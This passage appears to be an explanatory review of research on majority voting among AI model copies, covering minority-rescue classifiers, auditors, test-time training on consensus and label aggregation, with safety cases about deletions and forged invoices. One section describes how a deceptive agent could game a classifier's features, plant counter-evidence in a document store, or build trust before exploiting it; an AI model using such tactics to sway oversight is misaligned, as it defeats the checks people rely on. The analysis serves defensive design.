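A method that chooses among existing answers can correct a wrong majority vote only if one of those answers is right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and took a majority vote over each model's 16 responses to a question. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 responses was right in 87.7%. Choosing a different response could therefore have corrected at most 43% of the wrong votes. Some of the outvoted right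 answers may also be lucky guesses, as with the Colombian law questions.

The proportion was similar when different models debated. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all small or old models by now, on 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. Each model answered alone and then took part in two rounds of debate, stating in each round whether it had changed its position and why. The debate ended in a 2 to 1 split on 686 questions (39.1%), and the minority was right on 175 of those (25.5%). Majority voting was right on 74.3% of all questions, so it was wrong on about 451, and the minority was right on 39% of those.

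### What a debate record reveals

He and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate, from the record of a debate, the probability that the minority is right. The classifier combines many small decision trees and is not a language model. It uses 22 features of the debate:

- Ten describe how the models argued, such as whether the minority kept its position and brought in new arguments, and how often others endorsed each side's reasoning.
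- Four describe the votes, such as how many different answers there were before the debate.
- Eight come from GPT-4o, which graded both sides' reasoning without seeing the right answer.

The classifier overturns the vote if its estimate is above a threshold. For each benchmark, the researchers set a separate threshold that preserves at least 95% of correct majority votes. They compared this method with simpler rules and with a judge, GPT-4o, that read the whole debate and picked the winner.

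| Rule for the 686 split votes | Right flips | Wrong flips | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Compare GPT-4o's grades for the two sides | 7 | 3 | +0.2 points |
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

When the classifier overturned the majority, it was right 81% of the time, but it did so in only 39 of the 175 cases where the minority was right (22%). The gain of 1.7 points is probably somewhat too high, because He and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same predictions they report results on. The best single threshold for all six benchmarks gives a gain of 1.1 points.

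He and colleagues attribute the judge's failure to blind spots that it shares with the debaters. That may be part of the explanation, but the judge also flipped too readily. Its flips were right 43% of the time, better than the 25.5% expected from random flips, but when a rescue and a regression matter equally, a flip is worthwhile only if it is right more than half the time. Unlike the judge, the classifier had learned from debates with known answers and had a high threshold. In a smaller test by Ma and Zhang, a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, chose among a model's five most common answers. It raised accuracy by 4.9 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 1.1 on another.

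The judge would beat a plain majority vote if a rescue were worth more than 1.3 times the harm of a regression. It would beat the classifier only if that ratio were above 2.7, because it produced 31 more rescues than the classifier but also 85 more regressions.

The most useful features were about endorsements. The majority's lead was less trustworthy when the minority's reasoning received nearly as many endorsements as the majority's. The number of models that had switched sides without giving a substantive reason was also useful, which fits the earlier evidence that models often yield to a group without learning anything new. The ten features about how the models argued produced a gain of 1.25 points on their own, so most of the benefit did not depend on GPT-4o's grades.

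The classifier's success varied greatly by subject. On grade-school mathematics, it rescued 11 of 16 correct minorities and made no wrong flips. On common-sense questions, where several answers may be plausible, it rescued 3 of 54 and made two wrong flips.

### Where the arguments diverge

A judge that reads several long solutions has to follow all of them at once. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, narrow the task to the points where the solutions diverge. Their system, AgentAuditor, works as follows:

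1. It cuts each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps that mean nearly the same, so that the solutions form a tree with a shared trunk and a branch for each disagreement.
3. At each fork, an auditing model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of every branch, and picks the branch with the best support.
4. The system follows the chosen branches to a final answer.

In a problem about pizzas, the auditor rejected one branch that mixed up quantities from pizzas of different sizes and another that counted Kate, a person the problem did not mention. The remaining branch gave the minority answer, which was right.

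An auditor may simply pick the branch that more agents took. To discourage this, Yang and colleagues trained their auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches, chosen so that it could not tell which was right by counting how many agents took each one.

Across four benchmarks and four ways of organising the agents, AgentAuditor was on average about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote. When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, AgentAuditor recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on grade-school mathematics and 82% on competition problems. An ordinary judge, which read the full solutions, recovered the right answer in only 7% of such cases on the grade-school problems. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the right answer in 97% of cases on the grade-school problems and 92% on the competition problems.

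Those last two figures matter because the majority is usually right much more often than the minority. On the grade-school problems, AgentAuditor lost 2.7% of right majorities and recovered 65% of right minorities, so it helps if there is at least one right minority for every 24 right majorities. On the competition problems, it needs at least one for every ten.

The gains were also smaller with better models. On the grade-school problems, they were 3 to 4 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and about half a point with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which already got over 92% right by voting. Both models are tiny by current standards. Yang and colleagues also point out that auditing can't help when every agent makes the same mistake, because no branch of the tree then leads to the right answer.

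### Checks outside the discussion

In case B, the best evidence is the court order itself. For mathematics, the closest equivalent is a program that computes the answer. Ma and Zhang compared using such programs with asking for more reasoning. In each method, the software collected eight further responses and overrode the original vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer.

More reasoning by the same model overrode only about 1% of votes when five of the eight new responses had to agree, and none when seven had to. When the original vote was wrong, the new responses mostly disagreed with one another or repeated the mistake.

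Results were better when the model had to write a program to work out the answer, for example by searching through all the possibilities, and the software then ran it. Requiring six of eight programs to agree gave 2.59 rescues and no regressions per 100 cases, compared with 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions when only five had to agree. But 150 questions are too few to show that regressions never happen.

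The programs still corrected only about one wrong vote in eight. With the six-of-eight rule, 40% of wrong votes stood because too few programs produced a usable answer. A program may also run without errors but solve the wrong problem, since the same model translates the question into code.

Running the code seems to have mattered. In a small additional test with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang either executed the model's programs or asked the model to predict their output. Executing them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, though the overrides came from only five different questions. The predictions led to no overrides. Developers can also use such tool checks during training.

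Asking a stronger model for the eight further responses gave the most rescues, up to 9 per 100 cases. But an operator who has a stronger model could use it for everything, and no pair of models was clearly better than its stronger member. The weakest of the three models was right 69.6% of the time by itself, and 78% of the time with the strongest as a helper and a six-of-eight rule. The helper's eight responses, without the weaker model's 16, were right 84% of the time. With a five-of-eight rule, the pair did about as well as the helper alone.

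This is good advice for mathematics, but in a safety setting the operator may trust the strongest model least. The operator could then keep a weaker model with a long record of safe use as the default and accept some loss of accuracy.

### Testing a unanimous vote

If nobody dissents, there is no minority to examine. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied this problem with a system that answers medical exam questions by sampling a small model eight times. If the samples disagree, the system searches for evidence and tries again. With Qwen3-8B, all eight samples agreed on the first try for 59% of the questions in MedQA, a standard set. Of these 746 unanimous answers, 100 were wrong.

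The ProbeGuard method searches for evidence that a dissenter might have brought, namely documents that support other answers. It shows these to the model and counts how many of the eight samples still give the original answer. It also checks whether the eight explanations support one another, because samples that share only a misconception may each come with a different justification.

Documents with counter-evidence overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong unanimous answers on three benchmarks, compared with 3% to 6% of the right ones. The content of the documents accounted for nearly all of this difference. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without any documents overturned none of the 746 answers.

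Even so, replacing every overturned answer would do more harm than good. In a version of the MedQA test with neutral instructions, the documents overturned 12% of the wrong answers (about 12) and 3.6% of the right ones (about 23, because far more answers were right). ProbeGuard therefore uses the result to decide when to abstain. In tests that aimed to keep the error rate below 15%, it answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong, compared with 13.4% if it had answered them all.

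Late agreement was also less reliable than immediate agreement. The error rate was 13.4% when all samples agreed at once and 58% when they first agreed in the fourth round. Questions that cause long disagreements are harder, which explains some of the rise. The system also instructs the model to converge in later rounds, so some late agreement may result from that instruction. A log of every round lets an operator treat a late consensus with more suspicion than an immediate one.

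### Learning which voters to trust

An operator who uses several different models can give more weight to the reliable ones, but usually needs questions with known answers to measure reliability. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability only from how the models agree with each other. The method starts with a rough guess of each model's reliability and uses it to calculate how likely each answer is to be right. It then re-estimates each model's reliability as the average probability that its answers are right, and repeats both calculations until the figures settle. Each model's final weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right, as in the formula for unequal voters.

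This method was right 76.9% of the time in a test with nine models of up to 3 billion parameters and 1,560 questions, compared with 63.0% for a majority vote and 75.0% for the best single model. Counting eight samples from each model instead of one vote accounted for 8.4 points of the 13.9-point gain over majority voting, and the weights accounted for the other 5.5. On questions where at least one model was right but the right answer did not win the vote outright, the method chose correctly 55.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for majority voting.

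The method judges a model's reliability by its agreement with the others, so models that share a misconception can make one another look reliable and a lone correct model look unreliable. Rozza and colleagues found that their models agreed on wrong answers more often than the method assumes. The method was also overconfident. Its average confidence was 99%, but only 77% of its answers were right. An operator who sent only low-confidence answers to a person would therefore miss many errors.

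Track records can't settle case B in any event, since all five copies are the same model.

The "surprisingly popular" rule of Prelec and colleagues picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters themselves predicted, so it can be used on a single question without a track record. With human voters, it made 24% fewer errors than votes weighted by confidence, according to MIT News. Ai and colleagues tested a version for language models and give an example of how it can fail. Suppose two voters are always right and two others guess. When the guessers agree on the same wrong answer, the vote is 2 to 2. The two reliable voters always agree, so their agreement was predictable, and the rule picks the guessers' answer because it is more popular than expected.

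Ai and colleagues reverse the rule by comparing each answer's popularity with the popularity one would predict if the other voters had answered differently. The reversed rule favours voters who usually agree, and picks the right answer in the example. In a simulation with four voters who were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-way questions, the original rule was right 80% of the time, a majority vote 85% and the reversed rule 90%.

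Rewarding agreement helps when reliable voters agree because they know the answer, but it helps much less when they share an error. On a set of exam questions where at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong option, the majority was right 17% of the time and the reversed rule 19%. Ai and colleagues' best method, which weights the models by estimated accuracy, was right 25% of the time.

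### Disputes without an answer key

All of these results depend on an answer key. Yang and colleagues needed one to train their auditor, He and colleagues to train their classifier, and Wang and colleagues to decide when ProbeGuard should abstain. Rozza and colleagues estimate reliability without a key, but they assume that each question has a single right answer, and they still needed a key to test their estimates.

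Many safety disputes are partly about facts. In case B, someone can check whether the court order is genuine and still in force, and which records it covers. Knowing these facts would resolve most of the disagreement between the copies, and the law settles the rest.

Other disputes remain even when all the copies have the same facts. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter urging an elderly tenant to accept an offer to move out. Four copies write it because the offer is legal. The fifth refuses because the letter plays on the tenant's fear of being alone. No program can compute which response is right, and a search for counter-evidence would find arguments on both sides.

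The classifier's poor results on common-sense questions suggest that it would struggle here. Three of its nine wrong flips were on ambiguous questions, where the minority had argued well for an interpretation that the answer key did not accept. In a moral dispute, a good argument for the minority's view would likewise be weak evidence that the view is right.

Ai and colleagues tested their methods on preferences between pairs of chatbot replies, which are closer to value judgements than exam questions are. Their best method matched the recorded preference 73.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote. But this measures agreement with whoever labelled the data, so it can't show that an unpopular preference was better founded.

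Prelec and colleagues suggest using their rule for one-off questions such as legal disputes and panel decisions about scientific or artistic merit. In their experiments, though, they could always check the result against something, such as the market price of an artwork. For a purely moral question, the rule would identify the view that is more common than people expect, which can happen for many reasons besides the view being right.

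The idea behind AgentAuditor may carry over better. An auditor could trace the five copies' reasoning about the letter to the point where they first disagree, and report whether they disagree about a fact, a rule or a value. The software could then look up a disputed fact, such as whether the tenant has a valid lease, and send a person only the disputed value question, such as how much pressure is acceptable. Nobody in these studies has tried this, and a model may not describe its reasons accurately.

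If the legal department rules on every objection, a company could also collect these rulings over time and use them to train a classifier like the one in *Minority Sentinel*. The classifier would learn to predict the department's rulings, including any mistakes the department makes repeatedly.

### Sending the dispute to a person

A method that is too unreliable to override the vote may still be good at choosing cases for a person to review. The results of He and colleagues show how large the difference can be. Suppose that a reviewer examines the cases which each method would have flipped, and always decides correctly:

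| Cases sent to the reviewer | Reviews | Right minorities found | Reviews for each one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every split vote | 686 | 175 | 3.9 |
| Those flipped by the GPT-4o judge | 164 | 70 | 2.3 |
| Those flipped by the classifier | 48 | 39 | 1.2 |

The judge lowered accuracy by 1.4 points when it made the final decision, but would raise it by 4 points if it only selected cases for this reviewer. The classifier would raise it by 2.2 points. The choice of which list to send depends on the price of a review. At the earlier prices of $1,000 for a review and $50,000 for a wrongful deletion, an objection to a deletion is worth reviewing if it has more than a 2% chance of being right, so the company should send every split vote about a deletion to a person, even though the minority is usually wrong.

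The system's own recommendation can cause reviewers to make mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which doctors' diagnostic accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when they saw incorrect suggestions from a language model, even though they had been trained to use AI. A reviewer who first reads "four of five copies recommend deletion" may be influenced in the same way. It would be safer to show the request and the relevant documents first, then each side's reasons, and the vote count last. That order also gives the reviewer less reason to assume that the larger side knows more.

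The reviewer also has to be able to judge the matter. If a records clerk doesn't know whether a court order covers backup copies, the dispute should go to a lawyer. A moral dispute should go to someone with the authority to set the company's policy, whose answer can then guide similar cases.

### Keeping a record of dissent

ProbeGuard is meant to pass each unanswered question to a clinician, along with the documents that challenged the answer and a record of any dissent. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find these records useful.

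A record is worth keeping even when nobody reviews the case at the time. The company needs it to apply the cost rule, and can use it after an accident to find out whether a copy had objected. The record should contain each copy's first answer, the documents it opened, its final answer and its stated reason for any change. The agents should not be able to edit the record.

Courts have long recorded dissenting opinions on questions that have no answer key. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court allowed racial segregation on trains by seven votes to one. John Marshall Harlan, the lone dissenter, wrote that the Constitution is colour-blind. Later opponents of segregation could build on his dissent, and in 1954 the Court ruled against segregation in public schools.

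The 58 years in between show the limit of recorded dissent. It preserves an argument until others are ready to accept it, but does not protect anyone in the meantime. It therefore suits decisions that the company can reverse later. An objection to a deletion has to stop the action as well as be recorded.

### A harmful agent can argue well

Any method that lets a correct minority prevail can also be used by an agent that wants to do harm. In case A, the lone copy that proposes the payment could attach a letter, supposedly from the supplier, that explains the new account and warns of a penalty for late payment. The other four copies can respond only with general caution, so a judge may think the lone copy is the only one that did its research.

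None of the experiments in this section included an agent trying to deceive, but some of their errors show how one could succeed. In six of the nine cases where He and colleagues' classifier wrongly sided with the minority, the minority had behaved like a correct one by keeping its position, bringing in seemingly independent arguments or sounding confident. An agent that knew the classifier's features could produce most of them on purpose. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers had instructed to resist conformity, was the lone dissenter in six of the nine cases, so a stubborn agent may gain influence without intending to deceive.

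The other methods have similar weaknesses:

- AgentAuditor's auditing model reads only the agents' reasoning. It can catch a contradiction, but a forged letter need not contradict anything.
- ProbeGuard searches a collection of documents, and anyone who can add documents to that collection can plant counter-evidence. Ordinary documents already overturned up to 28% of right unanimous answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the most easily swayed of the three models.
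- An agent can earn a high reliability score by agreeing with the others for months and then use it once. The method of Rozza and colleagues caps reliability at 98%. On a yes-or-no question, a voter at that cap has a weight of 3.9 and outvotes four voters with a reliability of 70%, whose weights add up to 3.4.

The best protection is to get the evidence from a source the agent doesn't control. An employee can check the payment by calling the supplier on the number already on file, and the company can ask the court whether it issued the order. These checks will usually expose a forged letter, and they do little harm to an honest agent because a genuine order will pass. Mathematical programs are safer than arguments for a similar reason, provided that someone other than the dissenter writes them.

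A deceptive agent can also gain less when irreversible actions are hard to start and easy to stop. It can still waste a reviewer's time with objections, but it can't get the payment sent with one good forgery.

Moral arguments are the hardest case because no outside source can confirm their conclusions. A persuasive case for drastic action may come from an agent that has noticed a real injustice, one that has reasoned its way into a mistake, or one that is lying. The plausible steps that misled an agent can also mislead a reviewer. The reviewer can check the facts the argument relies on, ask someone who has not read it to consider the question independently, and choose a reversible response where one exists. These precautions delay an honest agent with a sound argument as much as a dishonest one, and if the matter is urgent, the delay may do irreparable harm.

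## What changes when the consensus is used to train the model?

A filter on outputs discards the refusal in case B, but another copy may refuse the next deletion. If the developer instead trains the model on the outputs that won the vote, the model refuses less often. Methods for rescuing a correct minority can't help if no copy refuses. The same training also has a welcome effect in case A, because the model pays fewer strangers.

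### Four rounds of training

Suppose that a model shows some tendency in a share p of its samples on one kind of request. In each round, the developer draws samples in threes, keeps the majority's output from each three, and trains the model until it shows the tendency exactly as often as the kept outputs do. By the three-voter formula, each round turns p into 3p² − 2p³:

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
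|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.6% | 80.3% | 89.9% |

If the company used the consensus only to filter outputs, a tendency that appears in 30% of single samples would get through the filter 21.6% of the time. Both rates would stay the same for as long as the company used the filter.

Training on the consensus weakens the safeguards that depend on dissent, because the same formula applies to harmful and warranted tendencies. Four rounds nearly eliminate a tendency found in 30% of copies, whether it is to pay forged invoices or to refuse an illegitimate order. The chance that at least one of five copies refuses the order then falls from 83% to 2%, and the chance that at least two refuse, which would flag the refusal as a repeated deviation, falls from 47% to 0.02%.

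The calculation assumes that samples are independent, only two outputs are possible, training reproduces the voted frequencies exactly, and nothing else in the training data counteracts the change. Real training may change the model by more or less than this in each round. Training on one kind of request can also change behaviour on others.

When the model is evenly divided on a request, the formula predicts no change. But a limited number of votes will rarely split exactly evenly, and later rounds amplify whichever side happened to win. In Larsen's study, models wavered between refusing copyright requests and complying with them, and training on the consensus could turn that wavering into a firm policy that nobody chose.

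### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (2025) introduced a method for training a model on its own majority votes. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model learns from the very questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. In the usual set-up, it works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the label.
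3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A training step makes the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely. It uses only 32 of the 64 responses, to save computation.
5. The program goes through the other questions and later returns to this one, so the updated model supplies the next set of votes.

Suppose 28 responses give the answer 12, 20 give 15, and the rest are scattered. The label is 12, even though most responses give other answers, and a careful solution that ends in 15 gets no more reward than nonsense. The next time the question comes up, more responses will probably give 12. Unlike the simple calculation, this method continues past the frequencies of the voted outputs until all the responses give the same answer.

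Training on the consensus can greatly improve accuracy. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. A majority vote over 16 samples from the untrained model reached only 65.0% and used 37 times as many tokens per question. On AIME 2024, 30 harder problems from an American competition, the vote scored higher, at 19.2% against 15.8% for the trained model. Cost is still a good reason to train on votes, because the operator pays for them once, during training, instead of on every request.

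### Agreement without accuracy

The method depends on the right answer being the most common one. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where nearly all the majority labels were wrong. The share of samples that agreed with the most common answer rose throughout training and approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

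The model started at 0.8% accuracy, so it had little to lose. The rise in agreement is more important, because a developer without an answer key would have seen the model becoming steadily more consistent, as it also would in successful training.

The same model's accuracy fell much further on 1,351 mathematics questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, dropping from 39.5% to 10.9% after majority-vote training. Wrong majorities may not fully explain so large a fall. Wang and colleagues also found that models forget answers they had already learned. Larger models did better, with a 3-billion-parameter version falling from 53.6% to 46.0% and a 7-billion-parameter version rising from 72.4% to 76.1%.

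As with voting on outputs, extra votes correct only the labels that are wrong because of an unlucky sample. Wang and colleagues point out that when the model's most common answer is wrong, you generally can't tell from the votes.

Their method therefore deals only with bad luck in sampling. It makes smaller updates when the vote is split and replays earlier answers to reduce forgetting. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model still collapsed on AIME 2025.

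### The correct-answer extinction window

Training on the consensus can also make a model stop giving the right answer to questions it could often solve before. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked how three small models did on individual problems during training. On 44.5% of the problems, the model was reliably right before training and stayed so. It got worse on 21.6% and went from wrong to right on only 0.7%. Most of the improvement in average accuracy came from more consistent answers to problems the model could already solve.

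The vote was often close at first. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none in the last third. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the right answer can still win, the correct-answer extinction window. Once a wrong answer becomes the consensus, the right one earns no reward and soon stops appearing, and it rarely becomes the consensus again.

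They detect the window with the flip rate, the share of recent training steps at which a problem's most common answer changed. The flip rate is high while answers compete and drops when one becomes dominant, often before accuracy visibly falls. For Llama on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had collapsed. Calculating it requires no answer key, but it can't show which answer became dominant. A problem the model has always solved also has a low flip rate, so the software records whether a problem ever had competing answers.

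The proposed remedy, TTRL-Guard, changes the training in three ways. It reduces the rewards for a problem while its most common answer keeps changing. It gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips some of the updates on problems where one answer has become dominant after competing with others.

With Qwen2.5-7B, TTRL-Guard reached 24.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 15.6% for ordinary majority-vote training, a difference of two or three problems out of 30. Its average over four problem sets rose from 42.3% to 45.5%, and rewarding minority answers by itself reached 44.1%. The share of MATH-500 problems on which Llama got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

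Those last figures are hard to reconcile with the others that Lin and colleagues report. If 60% of the problems got worse by an average of 63 points under ordinary training, Llama's overall accuracy should have fallen by almost 40 points, but the reported accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The figures may come from different stages of training, so they are better evidence that many problems got worse than of how much worse they got.

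The remedy also works only if the right answer already has a sizeable share of the votes. Lin and colleagues find it most useful when the model is initially right 30% to 70% of the time. In case B, each copy has a 20% chance of finding the court order, so the refusal would usually get less than a quarter of the votes and receive no reward. If 30% of the copies believed a forged invoice, the payment would usually receive a reward.

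Mixing saved outputs from the original model into each round of training also preserves a minority tendency. In the simple calculation, if these make up a fifth of each round's training examples, the tendency that started at 30% settles at about 7% instead of vanishing. Mixing in unfiltered outputs from the current model only slows the decline, because the current model produces fewer dissenting outputs each round. Saved outputs preserve harmful tendencies as well as warranted ones, unless someone has sorted them.

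### Labels that a program has checked

Liao and colleagues' method, T³RL, adds outside evidence before the vote. A second model turns each response into a short program, and software runs it. If the program's result matches the response's answer, that response counts five times in the vote. The rest of the training is unchanged. This kind of check can also override a vote when the model is in use, but in T³RL its result permanently changes the model.

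On AIME 2024, the small mathematics model scored 20.8% when trained with T³RL's labels and 15.8% when trained with plain majority labels. T³RL did better in all 15 combinations of model and test, and the average gain for each model was between 1.5 and 2.9 points. The checking model scored only 1.7% on AIME, so the gain did not come from copying a better solver.

The check was right only about 73% of the time, so using it to add weight in the vote was more reliable than discarding every response that failed it. The benefit can be much larger when a check is more dependable. Liao and colleagues also used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the task is to work out who is which from their statements. A logic solver can check the solutions exactly if the model has translated the puzzle correctly. The untrained model solved 52.1% of these puzzles. Training on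 majority labels lowered this to 48.6%, while training on checked labels raised it to 78.5%.

This is good evidence that the labels were the problem, since the two kinds of training differed only in how the program chose the labels. It is less helpful for the letter to the elderly tenant, because no solver exists for that task.

### Training on refusals

Majority-vote training can also make a model safer. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) mixed requests that a model should refuse into the mathematics questions used for training. They tested five small models with three collections of such requests, 15 combinations in all. In 12 of these, the model gave harmful replies less than half the time before training. Training lowered that rate in 11 of those 12, for instance from 36% to 2%, and left it at 1% in the twelfth.

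Khattar and colleagues conclude that the training reinforces whichever behaviour is dominant. The three combinations that started with mostly harmful replies only partly support this. The rate of harmful replies rose from 82% to 94% in one, barely changed in another (90% to 88%), and fell from 74% to zero in the third.

They attribute the stronger effect on refusals to how the program counted votes, which was by taking the end of each reply as the answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful replies end in many different ways, so refusals could win the vote even if only a quarter of the replies refused. This accident favoured safety here, but a harmful behaviour with a standard wording would have the same advantage over varied good replies.

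The training had side effects on other requests. All five models gained less in mathematics than they did without the added requests. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, reached 18% to 22% instead of 31.5%. Some models began to answer different problems with the same stock phrases. When the researchers added ordinary instructions instead of harmful requests, the three models they report on became more willing to comply with harmful requests. An operator who trains on the consensus about filing invoices should therefore also test how the model now handles court orders.

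### Noise and exceptions in older data

Researchers ran into the same difficulty long before language models, when they used votes to clean training data. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, trained three different kinds of classifier on part of a data set and had them predict the labels of the rest. A majority filter discards an example if at least two of the three classifiers disagree with its label, while a unanimity filter discards it only if all three do.

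To measure both kinds of mistake, Brodley and Friedl deliberately swapped some of the labels. These are the results for satellite data on vegetation, with about 14% of the labels wrong:

| Filter | Good examples discarded | Bad examples kept | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 76.5% |
| Majority | 20% | 18% | 85.0% |
| Unanimity | 7% | 42% | 82.8% |

The majority filter gave better accuracy here, even though it discarded a fifth of the good data. Brodley and Friedl recommend majority filtering when data are plentiful and requiring unanimity when data are scarce. This advice depends on good examples being interchangeable. If the filter discards the only examples of something, plentiful data of other kinds will not replace them.

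That happened with their records of bush fires in Australia, which rate each day from 1 (no fire) to 8 (a severe fire). Before the researchers had swapped any labels, the majority filter removed all but 49 of the 972 days with a fire (about 95%), including almost all of the 16 days in the two most severe classes. Accuracy still improved because about 70% of the days had no fire, so a classifier that nearly always predicts "no fire" is usually right, even though it would be of little use to a fire service.

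Brodley and Friedl suspect that the measurements could not distinguish the grades of fire, or that people had rated the fires inconsistently. In either case, the classifiers' disagreement with a label was poor evidence that the label was wrong. Brodley and Friedl do not solve the general problem of telling exceptions from noise. They describe an earlier method in which a human expert looks at unusual examples and decides whether each one is an exception or noise.

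### When people disagree about the label

Developers also commonly have several people judge whether a text is hateful or unsafe, then train the model on the majority's label. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) explains why this is riskier for such judgements than for plain facts. If nearly everyone agrees on what a photograph shows, a rater who disagrees was probably inattentive. But if a statement targets a small group, members of that group may see a harm that most of the other raters miss.

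*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all three saw something wrong but differed on whether it was hateful or merely offensive. Carelessness is unlikely to explain most of these cases, because the raters also marked the words they based their labels on, and in 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, the marked words overlapped by more than half.

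A model trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of the undisputed posts and 58% of the disputed ones. On the disputed posts, it matched a minority rater 29% of the time. The ratio of 58% to 29% is two to one, the same as in a typical split vote, so this result doesn't show that training suppressed minority judgements any further than the vote had. The model did lose the information that people had disagreed. When it was wrong about whether a post was hateful or offensive, its average confidence was still 71%.

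Muhumuza and colleagues tried two ways of preserving disagreement between raters. The first trains the model on the proportions, so a two-to-one split becomes 67% and 33%. The second gives the model a separate output for each rater, which *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) recommends for preserving minority perspectives. Neither improved accuracy on the disputed posts, but separate outputs lowered the average confidence in those errors to 50%. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority, so a model that faithfully reproduced the minority's view would score badly. The researchers also averaged the separate outputs at the end, a further handicap because averaging is close to taking a majority vote.

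Lower confidence is still useful, because software can send uncertain posts to a person.

The minority view depends on who is asked. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, cites a finding that changing the composition of the jury altered 14% of decisions about toxic content. Majority labels are less of a problem in clear cases. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) found that these labels capture people's opinions well when a post is plainly sexist.

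In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined what majority voting removes from safety labels for chatbot conversations. Their program used each demographic group's labels to learn simple rules that mark a conversation as unsafe if it contains certain features. Most groups had rules that identified conversations they considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. In one such conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and changed the subject. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it.

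Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those learned from the majority, so that the model covers anything that any one group flags. This amounts to a veto within the training data, with the same risk of too many objections. The added rules can also only mark a text as unsafe, never as safe, so a minority that finds a text acceptable is still overruled when the majority wants to block it.

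### When removal is the aim

When a developer knows that a tendency is harmful, the main advantage of training is that its effect is permanent. A filter protects only the requests that pass through it, so anyone who calls the model directly or copies its weights gets the unfiltered tendency. An operator may also switch off the extra samples to save money. Training can reduce diversity, but that is no reason to preserve a harmful tendency such as a 1% chance of paying strangers. In the simple calculation, two rounds of training reduce the failure rate from 1% to about one in four million, with only one sample per request.

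This argument applies to harmful tendencies, not to minority outputs in general. It also makes the vote less necessary, because a developer who can recognise the harm can label it directly. If the company decides that no agent may pay an unverified account, it can penalise every such payment in training, even on requests where 60% of the copies make the payment. Training on the majority would make those payments more common. The company can also reward the refusal based on the court order, although only one copy in five produced it.

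A vote is then most useful for flagging disputed cases for a person to decide, and the developer can train on those decisions. Penalising cheating may still only teach a model to hide it better, a danger Christiano described.

Removing a tendency by training is harder to undo than filtering an output, so the developer should keep the earlier version of the model and a set of past cases in which a lone copy was right. Running each new version many times on those cases would show whether it still dissents. If refusals in cases like B fall from 20% of samples to 3%, the training has removed dissent that the developer wanted to keep, even though average accuracy on ordinary requests may have risen.
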